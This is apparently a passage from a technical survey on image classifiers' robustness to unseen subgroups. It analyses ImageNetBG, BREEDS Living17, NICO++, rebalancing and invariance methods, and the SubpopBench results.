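In ImageNetBG, the training photographs are ordinary and the test images are altered. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, created the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They then used an algorithm to cut out the object in each photograph and place it on the background of another photograph from a randomly chosen class. To remove the second photograph's own object, they deleted the rectangle around it and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of scenery beside the rectangle.

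The new backgrounds therefore come from the same collection and the same nine classes as the training photographs. Yang and colleagues count the dataset as attribute generalization because the classifier doesn't observe the test backgrounds during training. Each individual background is new, but so is nearly every photograph in an ordinary test set. The training photographs of birds and fish already include plenty of sky and water, so a fish against the sky is new mainly as a combination. Xiao and colleagues don't label their backgrounds by kind, which leaves some doubt, but ImageNetBG seems much closer to a set of missing pairings than to a missing attribute value. Some of its pairings are even familiar, since a random choice among nine classes should put about one object in nine on a background from its own class.

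The training photographs also contain the spurious correlation between background and class that comes with missing pairings. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on ordinary photographs of the nine classes, then tested it on photographs from which a rectangle containing the object had been deleted. It named the right class for 43.6% of them, while guessing would give 11.1%. The size of the rectangle may have helped, but probably only a little, because a network trained on objects with random backgrounds reached only about 15%. SubpopBench could not measure this correlation without attribute labels.

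Some of the difficulty of ImageNetBG comes from image editing rather than from unfamiliar pairings of object and background. Xiao and colleagues made a control set by pasting each object onto a background from its own class, which introduces the same rough edges and traces of the old background. The ResNet-50 labelled 96.3% of the original images correctly, 89.9% of the control images and 75.6% of those with random backgrounds. Of the 20.7 points lost with random backgrounds, 6.4 were also lost in the control set, where the backgrounds still matched the class.

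### Living17 and the construction of BREEDS

Living17 is one of four tasks in BREEDS, the benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues. It has 17 classes of living things, each made up of four ImageNet categories, two for training and two for testing. The training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. The training apes are gibbons and orangutans, and the test apes are gorillas and chimpanzees. Every test image therefore shows a subclass that is absent from the training data. SubpopBench has 100 of these test images per class.

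Living17 has no labels for backgrounds, but they probably change with the animals. The training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, while the test bears are brown bears and polar bears, which people tend to photograph on ice or snow. An error on a polar bear could come from its unfamiliar coat or its unfamiliar surroundings, and Living17 provides no way to tell which. SubpopBench trains networks for this dataset from scratch, whereas a backbone pretrained on ImageNet might already have learned from images of papillons and polar bears.

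Santurkar and colleagues tested classifiers on unseen subclasses without collecting new photographs. Existing datasets seldom record subclasses, so they merged similar labels from a dataset's finest level into broader classes and used the original labels as subclasses. They randomly divided the subclasses of each broad class in half, trained a network on one half and tested it on the other. All the photographs come from one collection, so differences in how people gathered or processed them can't explain a drop in accuracy. In the published version of their paper, they note that the same procedure works with attributes, such as the brand in product reviews or the location in street scenes. The training data would then lack some attribute values instead of some subclasses.

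ImageNet's classes already belong to WordNet, a hierarchy that organizes words by meaning. Santurkar and colleagues found it a poor guide to appearance. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is also 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so categories at the same depth can be very fine in one place and coarse in another. Some entries have several parents, which would put one photograph into two classes. The team revised the hierarchy by hand, deleting abstract entries, reattaching the entries below them, and moving others up or down until each level contained comparable categories with one parent each.

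The revised hierarchy yielded four tasks. Entity-13 has 13 very broad classes, such as "mammal", with 20 subclasses each. Entity-30 has 30 narrower classes with eight subclasses each. Living-17 and Non-living-26 have four subclasses per class, and the classes in Non-living-26 include "fence" and "ball".

### People and networks on unseen subclasses

This kind of test is fair only if the unseen subclasses still look like members of their class. Santurkar and colleagues checked this with paid annotators. Each annotator saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed groups, for example two kinds of dog and two kinds of crab, then assigned 12 new photographs to the groups. Annotators were only slightly less accurate on unseen subclasses than on familiar ones, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better with the revised groups than with groups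 taken directly from WordNet.

The team withheld the group names so that annotators would judge by appearance alone, but this couldn't remove what the annotators already knew. Anyone who sees a group of bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognize dogs, and has probably seen a Great Pyrenees before. The experiment shows that the groups make visual sense to people, but not that anyone could learn what a dog is from two breeds.

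Networks lost far more accuracy. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, the results were:

| Task | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Points lost | Unseen subclasses after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29.1 | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38.1 | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34.2 | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46.3 | 76.6% |

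These are large losses, but the networks remained well above chance, which is about 6% for 17 classes and 4% for 26. The features they had learned carried over to new subclasses to some extent. Across six network designs, those with higher accuracy on familiar subclasses also tended to keep a larger fraction of that accuracy on unseen ones.

Santurkar and colleagues compared networks with people by giving their best network, a DenseNet-121, the same choice between two classes that the annotators had. It did better than the annotators on familiar subclasses and worse on unseen ones.

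The team kept the features that the network had learned and retrained only its final layer, using labelled examples of the unseen subclasses. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. Much of the information needed to recognize the new subclasses was therefore already in the features, but the final layer didn't use it well because it hadn't been trained on these animals and objects. Retraining helps to diagnose the problem but doesn't solve it, because it requires examples of the subclasses that are supposed to be missing. The figures are also slightly inflated, since the team chose the learning rate for this step by its accuracy on the test images.

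Some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the classes themselves. In Entity-30, the training examples of "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the test examples include acorns and ears of corn. The test examples of "footwear" include knee pads. An annotator choosing between footwear and fish will label a knee pad as footwear, but a network choosing among 30 classes, including "garment", has a much harder task. This problem affects the accuracies in the table but not the comparison between people and networks, in which both choose between two classes.

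### The interventions in BREEDS

Santurkar and colleagues then tried four training techniques that other researchers had designed to make networks less sensitive to altered images. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most misleads the network. Stylized training repaints the images so that texture is less useful and shape matters more. A third technique adds random noise to the pixels, and a fourth erases a random block of the image. All four make some features unreliable during training, in the hope that the network will rely on features that also hold for new subclasses.

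The ranges below cover all four tasks, with two network designs for each technique and two strengths of adversarial training:

| Technique | Change in accuracy on unseen subclasses, compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Erased blocks | −0.7 to +1.4 points |
| Adversarial training | −4.3 to +0.8 points |
| Random pixel noise | −14.2 to −6.7 points |
| Stylized images | −15.6 to −11.3 points |

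None of the gains exceeds the margin of error of the individual results, which is 1 to 2.5 points. The main evidence for the techniques comes from another measure, relative accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen subclasses divided by accuracy on familiar ones. On Entity-13, milder adversarial training raised the relative accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68% to 70%. Part of this increase came from lower accuracy on familiar subclasses, which is of little use to anyone who needs correct labels. Even by this measure, no technique gained more than a few percentage points.

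The poor results with stylized images suggest that texture matters for these classes. Fur, scales and feathers help identify an animal, and a technique that discourages their use can remove core features along with misleading ones. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune every setting, and they expected that weaker pixel noise would have done less damage. In the published version, they add that such techniques help much more against corrupted images than against unseen subclasses, and conclude that unseen subclasses may need different methods.

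### Borderline cases

Unseen subclasses can be close to the familiar ones or far from them, a difference the yes-or-no check misses. Santurkar and colleagues tested the effect of this distance by varying how they divided subclasses between training and test sets. In an easy split, the two sets contain closely related subclasses, such as a terrier in each. In a hard split, whole branches of the hierarchy appear in only one set. Accuracy on familiar subclasses was about the same for every split, but accuracy on unseen ones was considerably lower for the hard splits.

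Backgrounds also vary by degree. In *NICO++*, Zhang and colleagues group several settings under each shared context, so "water" covers both swimming pools and rivers. If all the training photographs of dogs in water show rivers, a dog in a pool belongs to a familiar subgroup, although the bright blue background is new. As with lawns and grass, if pools and rivers were separate categories, the dog in a pool would be a missing pairing, or a missing attribute value if no other class appears in a pool.

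The definition doesn't directly apply to an attribute that varies continuously, such as brightness. Any exact level of brightness has probability zero in training, so every test photograph would count as unseen. People first have to divide the range into categories, and what counts as missing depends on where they put the boundaries. The categories also don't show whether a new value lies between familiar ones. Dusk falls between noon and midnight in brightness, so a classifier trained on photographs from those two times has examples on both sides of it. A classifier trained only on photographs from morning and noon has to extrapolate much further to handle night, which is darker than any of its examples.

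A new class is a different problem. A classifier for cats and dogs has no correct label for a rabbit, whatever features it has learned. Santurkar and colleagues distinguish their work from zero-shot learning, which aims to recognize new classes, usually from descriptions. In BREEDS the labels stay the same, and the classifier only has to assign an unfamiliar animal to the right one.

Whether an unseen group is a missing subclass or a new class can depend on the labels alone. If a classifier was trained without papillons, they are a missing subclass when its label is "dog", but a new class when its labels are the names of other breeds. Wolves are a new class for a classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog", but would be a missing subclass if the second label were "canine". In Living-17, dogs, wolves and foxes are separate classes, so a network trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese has to classify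 a Great Pyrenees as a dog and distinguish it from a white wolf, even though both were absent from its training data.

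## Why rebalancing cannot reach a subgroup with no examples

Many methods for raising worst-group accuracy rebalance the training data by giving examples from rare subgroups more influence. The argument that rebalancing can't help an absent subgroup has two premises. The first is that a training method compares classifiers only by what they do on the training examples. The second is that an absent subgroup has no training examples, so it contributes no loss. It follows that if two classifiers agree on every training subgroup and differ only on the absent one, the method has no basis for choosing between them.

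### Two classifiers with the same training loss

The balanced training set of 1,000 photographs contains cats and dogs indoors and on grass but none in snow. One possible classifier uses only core features. Another makes the same predictions indoors and on grass but predicts "cat" whenever it detects snow. Their outputs are identical on all 1,000 training photographs. On test photographs taken in snow, the first might be 95% accurate for both animals, while the second classifies every cat correctly and every dog incorrectly, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

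A better formula for combining the losses would not help. Suppose that $k$ subgroups have training examples and that a method minimizes some function $F$ of their losses:

$$\min_f \; F\big(L_1(f), \dots, L_k(f)\big)$$

The two classifiers have the same $L_1$, the same $L_2$ and so on, so they have the same $F$, whatever $F$ is.

When a pairing is missing, the wrong classifier can have the lower loss. In the set of 2,000 photographs, answering "dog" in snow is always right, even for blurry photographs that a core-feature classifier might get wrong. Rebalancing can remove the correlations in the other two settings, for example by giving the 200 cats on grass the same total weight as the 700 dogs on grass. There are no cats in snow to reweight, so the weighted share of dogs there stays at 100% whatever the weights are.

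### Importance weights

The simplest form of rebalancing multiplies each subgroup's loss by its test share divided by its training share. With these importance weights, the training data gives the same average loss as the test data would:

$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g = \sum_g \alpha_g \, \frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g} \, L_g$$

The weights for a subgroup that makes up a quarter of the test data are:

| Training share | Photographs out of 1,000 | Importance weight |
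|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 / 0, undefined |

In the first three rows, the number of photographs times the weight is always 250, so the subgroup has a quarter of the total influence, as it should. In the third row, a single photograph has all of that influence, and a network can memorize it without learning much about the subgroup. In the last row, the subgroup has no photographs and therefore no loss to multiply, so no weight can give it any influence.

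Developers often don't know the test shares, and can instead weight each group by the inverse of its training frequency. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling every group with equal probability, which also can't be done for a group with no examples. If developers leave the absent subgroup out, the weighted loss covers only the subgroups that make up 75% of the test data. A classifier with a 4% error rate on those subgroups could have an overall error rate from 3% to 28%, depending on its error rate on the absent subgroup.

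### Methods that look for the worst group

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It starts with a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps. It draws an example from some group $g$ and computes the loss $\ell$, then raises that group's weight according to the loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta \ell}$$

Next, it rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Finally, it changes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers $\ell$, by an amount proportional to $q_g$. With $\eta = 0.01$, if one group's loss stays at 2 and another's at 0.1, the first group's weight will be about 6.7 times the second's after 100 draws from each.

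Even if the list of groups included cats in snow, the method would have no examples of them to draw. The group's weight would never rise, and rescaling would shrink it as other groups' weights grew.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples, because models tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ worked best, which adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. For an empty group, the formula divides by zero. Treating the result as infinite would make cats in snow the worst group permanently, again with no examples to train on.

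Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. When SubpopBench withholds attribute labels, methods that use subgroups must use classes instead. For the 2,000 photographs, group DRO would then have two groups, 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and these groups would not reveal that a subgroup is missing.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed JTT, a method that finds difficult training examples without group labels. It first trains a network in the standard way for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on data in which each of these examples appears $\lambda$ times. If the first network misclassifies 60 of the 2,000 photographs and $\lambda$ is 10, the second trains on 1,940 + 600 = 2,540 photographs. The 60 mistakes might include many cats on grass and dogs indoors, but they can't include a cat in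 snow, because the training data has none. The first network probably makes few mistakes on dogs in snow either, so repeating its mistakes does little to weaken the link between snow and dogs in the second network.

Another approach, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest losses. It protects every subpopulation above a certain size, whether or not anyone has named it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use a related idea to test finished models. They look for the worst subpopulation $Q$ that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population $P$:

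$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q', \qquad a \ge \alpha > 0$$

Here $Q'$ is the rest of the population. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest $\alpha = 5\%$, the share of the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A good result then covers any combination of age and race with at least that share. An absent subgroup would need $a = 0$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, however small $\alpha$ is.

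### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network trains. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), trains the network in the standard way and then replaces only its last layer, which sets how much each feature counts. It trains the new layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The setting no longer predicts the animal in this set, so the new layer can rely more on features of the animal.

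The balanced set contains every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. If the smallest group is empty, the balanced set is empty too. Leaving that group out avoids this, but every snow photograph in the set still shows a dog.

Classifier retraining (CRT) also replaces only the last layer, but it reuses the training data and balances the classes rather than the subgroups. It can therefore still run when a subgroup is empty, but it does nothing specifically to make up for the missing examples. The 2,000 photographs already have equal numbers of cats and dogs, so CRT would sample them in the same proportions as standard training.

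DFR usually takes its balanced set from the validation data. In the version of NICO++ that Yang and colleagues use, this data includes the pairings missing from the training data, so DFR may train its last layer on them. Other methods can benefit less directly if developers use the validation images to choose between trained networks. In both cases, development involves some examples of the missing subgroup.

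### Invariance penalties

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data divided into environments, such as hospitals or the settings of the cat and dog photographs. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Suppose that artificial light indicates the right animal in 90% of the photographs from one environment and 70% from another. The best weight for this cue, in log-odds, is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the first environment and ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. A core feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments has a best weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 in each.

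In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, give the usual form, which for a classifier with score $f$ amounts to

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment. An environment without examples adds no term to the sum. To include snow, IRM would need labelled photographs of both animals there. If it had only dogs in snow, the best classifier for that environment would always answer "dog", and the penalty could count against a classifier that relied on core features.

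CORAL and MMD act on features instead of predictions. CORAL penalizes differences between groups in the means and covariances of their features. MMD uses a more general measure of the distance between the groups' feature distributions. Both could use photographs taken in snow without animal labels, so unlabelled images might be enough when an attribute value is missing from the labelled data.

Matching the distribution of features across settings can do harm when a pairing is missing. In the set of 2,000 photographs, 80% of the indoor photographs show cats and all the snow photographs show dogs. To give the features the same distribution in both settings, the network would have to represent many dogs in snow the same way it represents cats indoors. Developers could avoid this by comparing dogs only with dogs and cats only with cats, but they would have no cats in snow to compare.

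The snow-rule classifier escapes all three penalties, because it can have the same features and outputs as the core-feature classifier on every training photograph.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise is too strong, because training also depends on the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large weights. A rule for snow may need extra weights, so the penalty could favour the classifier without that rule. But the penalty can just as easily favour a shortcut. When Sagawa and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 1 in standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training image, and it lost accuracy on the rare ones.

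Useful features can also carry over to an absent subgroup. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the test set included the missing pairings. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions. It was pretrained on ImageNet, though, so some of this knowledge may not have come from Waterbirds.

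They found a similar pattern in networks without pretraining. Each image has an easy top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder bottom half that determines the label. When the halves always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised that accuracy to a high level when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but did not do so reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognize than a 0 or 1. Even where retraining worked, it required examples of the mismatched pairings. Without them, developers need another reason to trust an object's features over those of its surroundings, such as an assumption about how the two combine.

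Data augmentation can undermine the second premise by creating examples of the absent subgroup. Developers could cut cats out of indoor photographs and paste them onto snow from the dog photographs. The new images would contribute to the training loss, so any of the rebalancing methods could use them. Creating these images relies on the developers' knowledge that a cat remains a cat on any background.

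Manufactured examples may help even if the new background is missing from all the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. This improved its accuracy on new images with swapped backgrounds and on objects pasted onto paintings, even though the retraining images included no paintings. It helped much less with drawings and other artistic versions of the objects themselves. Pasting also can't produce a missing subclass, such as a dog breed, because it leaves the object unchanged.

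Other forms of augmentation are less targeted. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. An equal blend of a cat indoors and a dog in snow would be labeled "half cat, half dog". This puts some cat features next to snow and may weaken the rule that snow means dog, but it isn't an example of a cat in snow.

### How many environments invariance needs

Invariance methods could extend to a new setting if the training settings vary enough. A cue that stops working in any training setting would fail the IRM condition, and features that meet the condition in many settings might also work in snow. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this is true for a simple model.

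Their model has two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The core features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment. The environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which can change between environments. The input is a function of all these features, and they can in principle be recovered from it. There are $E$ training environments, each with unlimited data, and $d_e$ environmental features.

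If this function is linear and IRM uses a linear representation, the solution uses only core features when $E > d_e$ and works in every environment, including new ones. When $E \le d_e$, the solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

The threshold comes from counting equations. A sum of environmental features with weights $v$ has the same relationship with the label in every environment if, up to a common scale,

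$$v \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \qquad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This gives $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknown weights. The equations generally have a solution if $d_e \geq E$ and none otherwise.

Suppose two environmental features have equal variances. For cats, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, and for dogs the signs are reversed. The sum of the features averages 4 for cats in both environments, so it appears invariant. A third environment where the features averaged 1 and 1 for cats would show that it isn't, because the sum would average 2. If the averages for cats in snow were −1 and −1, a classifier that relied on the sum would tend to confuse cats with dogs.

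Photographs probably have far more than two environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that complex data will usually have many more of these features than training environments, and even NICO++ has only six contexts in SubpopBench. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, gives a more demanding general condition for the linear case, in which the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. Two environments were often enough in its experiments, however, so a particular problem can need fewer than the general condition requires.

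No comparable guarantee exists for the non-linear case, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* leaves to future work. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM objective and almost always agrees with the best invariant predictor on the training data. In an environment sufficiently different from those in training, it gives the same answers as a predictor from standard training on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features there point to the wrong label, its accuracy is close to zero. This predictor is a mathematical counterpart of the snow-rule classifier, but the proof shows only that it exists, not that training would find it.

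Even the positive result depends on conditions that may not hold. Someone has to divide the data into environments, and Wang and colleagues note that learning without this requires extra information or a built-in preference. If a shortcut varies only weakly across the environments, the method may keep it. The model also assumes that core features have the same distribution everywhere, which is doubtful for a missing subclass such as terriers.

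The no-loss argument therefore shows that any guarantee for snow needs an assumption beyond the training losses. A network could still succeed without a guarantee, because the core-feature classifier and the snow rule fit the 1,000 photographs equally well, and the network may well end up closer to the core-feature classifier.

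## What training methods achieve on unseen subgroups

The main experimental evidence on how training methods perform on unseen subgroups comes from SubpopBench, in which Yang and colleagues found large gains for some shifts but none for attribute generalization. The attribute generalization result rests on three datasets that measure slightly different things, and a method published in 2025 reportedly scores much higher on all three.

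### The design of SubpopBench

The benchmark's 20 methods include standard training and nine others from the discussion of rebalancing: group DRO, CVaR DRO, JTT, DFR, CRT, IRM, CORAL, MMD and Mixup. Eight more come from research on class imbalance. ReSample and ReWeight give every class the same total influence, and SqrtReWeight and CBLoss are milder versions. Balanced softmax corrects the predicted probabilities for class size, LDAM uses a larger margin for rare classes, and focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. ReWeightCRT retrains the last layer like CRT, but weights the examples instead of resampling them. The last two methods are LfF and LISA. LfF trains a biased network alongside a second network and reweights the second network's loss to counter the bias. LISA blends pairs of examples within and across attributes.

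Yang and colleagues give every method the same tuning budget. For each dataset, they try 16 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01. They pick the best combination on the validation set, retrain with it from three random seeds and report the average. One pass over all 20 methods and 12 datasets would take 20 × 12 × (16 + 3) = 4,560 training runs, and the whole study trained more than 10,000 models.

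The study has three settings, in which developers have attribute labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, or for neither. The main results use the last setting, which Yang and colleagues consider the hardest and most realistic. IRM, CORAL and MMD need attribute labels in training, so the main results cover only standard training and 16 alternatives.

Developers without attribute labels also need another way to choose between trained models. Yang and colleagues keep the version with the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set. On average over the 12 datasets, this rule gives a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below that of an ideal choice based on the test set, whereas choosing by average accuracy gives one 10.2 points below. On NICO++, the rule falls 5.3 points short, which is more than most methods gain on any of the three datasets scored below.

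### Gains under each shift

To find out where rebalancing helps, Yang and colleagues split each network into its feature extractor and its classifier, the final layer. They trained each part in three ways: on the data as it is, on balanced samples, and with weights that favour small groups. They then averaged worst-group accuracy over the datasets assigned to each shift. The changes from standard training, in percentage points, were:

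| Dominant shift | Rebalancing the features | Rebalancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, standard training apparently learned good enough features, but the classifier used them badly. Attribute imbalance showed the reverse pattern, with a much smaller effect. For attribute generalization, neither changing the features nor changing the classifier helped. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that standard training always learns sufficient features and that only the last layer needs correcting.

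An earlier comparison by Wiles and colleagues was somewhat more hopeful. They used four synthetic and two real datasets, and in one of the shifts they tested, which they call unseen data shift, an attribute value is missing from training. Pretraining and data augmentation often gave large gains over standard training, although no method was best across all datasets and shifts. The two studies need not conflict, because most of the alternatives to standard training in SubpopBench change how much each example counts, and only Mixup and LISA create new examples.

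### Scores on the three datasets

The averages for attribute generalization come from NICO++, with its missing pairings of object and context, ImageNetBG, with its swapped backgrounds, and Living17, with its missing subclasses. When developers have no attribute labels, the worst-group accuracies are:

| Method | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Living17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 46.5 |
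| Group DRO | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 46.2 |
| DFR | 38.0 ± 3.8 | 74.4 ± 1.8 | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 46.2 |
| CRT | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 78.2 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 47.5 |
| ReWeightCRT | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 48.0 |

On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with strong class imbalance, standard training scores 41.7% and each of the other four methods scores between 74% and 76%. No gain in the table above is close to that size. Of the 16 alternatives, only DFR (38.0%) and balanced softmax (35.6%) beat standard training on NICO++. Six beat it on ImageNetBG, by at most 1.4 points.

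Results on Living17 are more mixed. Eight of the 16 alternatives score higher than standard training, and ReWeightCRT gains 5.4 points, but it is doubtful that this gain is a real exception to the rule that nothing helps, because the classes are balanced. Every class has the same number of training images, so ReWeight, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss give every image the same weight and are identical to standard training. As expected, all three score 27.7 ± 1.1. ReWeightCRT also has no imbalance to correct, so it only trains the last layer a second time on the same data. CRT in effect does the same thing, yet scores 2 points lower than ReWeightCRT.

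ReSample's result suggests how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the method. When classes are the same size, ReSample draws images with the same probabilities as standard training, yet it scores 31.4% on Living17, a gain of 3.7 points. The difference may come from the random search for settings. The ± figures don't include variation from that search because they cover only the three final runs.

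ImageNetBG's classes are also equal in size, and the same three methods again match standard training exactly. So on two of the three datasets, methods that balance the classes had no imbalance to correct, and the developers had no attribute labels to balance anything else. These results are consistent with the argument that rebalancing can't help an absent subgroup, but they add little support because the methods barely changed the training. Methods that do change training on balanced classes provide a better test. On Living17, Mixup gains 2.1 points and JTT gains 0.6, while focal loss loses 0.8, LfF loses 1.3 and LDAM loses 3.4. On ImageNetBG, Mixup gains 0.1 points and JTT gains 0.2, while LfF loses 6.7.

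### NICO++ and the smallest groups

NICO++ is the only one of the three datasets with attribute labels, so its score is a true worst-group accuracy. Oddly, though, CRT and ReWeightCRT get 33.3% in all three runs, and ReWeight gets 25.0% in all three. A group with the full quota of 50 test images can't produce either score, because 33.3% requires a number of images divisible by three and 25.0% requires a number divisible by four.

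The averages for other methods also fit runs at a few fixed values. If the ± figures are standard errors, which means the spread of the three runs divided by √3, several rows can be decoded:

| Method | Reported score | Three runs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 40.0, 40.0, 25.0 |
| Balanced softmax | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 40.0, 33.3, 33.3 |
| SqrtReWeight | 32.8 ± 3.5 | 40.0, 33.3, 25.0 |
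| JTT, ReSample, focal loss | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 25.0 |
| Mixup | 30.0 ± 4.1 | 40.0, 25.0, 25.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 27.8 ± 2.3 | 33.3, 25.0, 25.0 |

This reconstruction is uncertain, partly because Yang and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard deviations. But it fits another of their results, in which standard training of the same network scores 25.0% in one setting and 40.0% in another.

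Only pairings absent from training have fewer than 50 test images, so a score of 25.0% or 33.3% must come from one of these pairings, which the benchmark was designed to test.

The groups seem to be tiny. The test set is 517 images short of full quotas, which is consistent with 11 incomplete pairings having three test images each. In a group of three, 33.3% means one correct answer, and the next possible score is 66.7%. The ten-point difference between standard training and ReWeight could therefore reflect only one or two photographs per run.

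Taking the worst of many tiny groups also produces low scores by chance. With attribute labels, standard training classifies 84.5% of all NICO++ test images correctly. Suppose that it were equally accurate on the missing pairings. The probability of at most one correct answer in a group of three would be

$$3 \times 0.845 \times 0.155^2 + 0.155^3 \approx 0.065$$

and the probability that this happens in at least one of 11 such groups would be $1 - 0.935^{11}$, or about 52%. In this example, a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% would be unremarkable even if the missing pairings were no harder than the rest. The true group sizes may be different, and the missing pairings probably are harder. But a single worst-group figure can't show how much harder, and the accuracy on all missing pairings together would be far more informative.

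When developers have attribute labels, the ranking on NICO++ changes. CRT rises to 43.3%, and Mixup and LISA to 42.7%, compared with 37.6% for standard training. DFR and ReWeightCRT fall to 23.7% and 23.3%. In this idealized comparison, Yang and colleagues chose the models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. With groups of a few images, a model chosen this way can score well by luck, so CRT's 5.7-point gain is weak evidence that the labels help. CRT and ReWeightCRT are closely related methods, so the 20-point gap between them more likely reflects instability than a difference in quality.

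DFR's fall may come from training its last layer on too few examples. With attribute labels, the rarest pairing limits the size of DFR's balanced set. If that pairing has one validation image, the set contains at most 360 images for 60 classes. DFR's average accuracy also drops, to 75.6%, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Worst classes in ImageNetBG and Living17

For the other two datasets, the score is the accuracy on the worst class, which hides differences in accuracy between unseen subclasses. In Living17, the worst class might be bears, with brown bears and polar bears scored together in the test set. If the network recognized every brown bear and no polar bear, the class would score 50%.

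Worst-class accuracy also combines the effect of the shift with how hard the class already is. Some classes are hard to tell apart even when all their subclasses are familiar, and one of them can be the worst class for that reason alone. Isolating the effect of the shift requires the same class's accuracy on familiar subclasses or ordinary backgrounds. SubpopBench compares methods with one another and doesn't provide that accuracy.

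Living17 has 100 test images per class, so ReWeightCRT's gain of 5.4 points over standard training amounts to five or six images per run. At an accuracy of 27.7%, the sampling error for 100 images is about 4.5 points. For ImageNetBG, which has 450 test images per class, it is about 2 points. All methods are tested on the same images, so the error in the difference between two methods is probably smaller. Still, the ± figures cover only variation between runs, so they understate the uncertainty in how well a method would do on new images.

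How researchers choose among trained models can matter more than which training method they use. Standard training scores 76.8% on ImageNetBG under the usual validation rule, but 81.0% when Yang and colleagues choose models by their test scores. ImageNetBG has no attributes to provide, and standard training wouldn't use them anyway, so the 4.2-point gain comes entirely from the change in model selection. Under the usual rule, no other method beats standard training by even half that much.

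SubpopBench trains its Living17 networks from scratch but starts from a pretrained ResNet-50 for the other image datasets. The low scores on Living17 therefore reflect both the unseen subclasses and the need to learn all features from about 40,000 images. Comparing them directly with the scores on ImageNetBG or NICO++ doesn't show which kind of unseen subgroup is harder.

### Whether these benchmarks can rank methods

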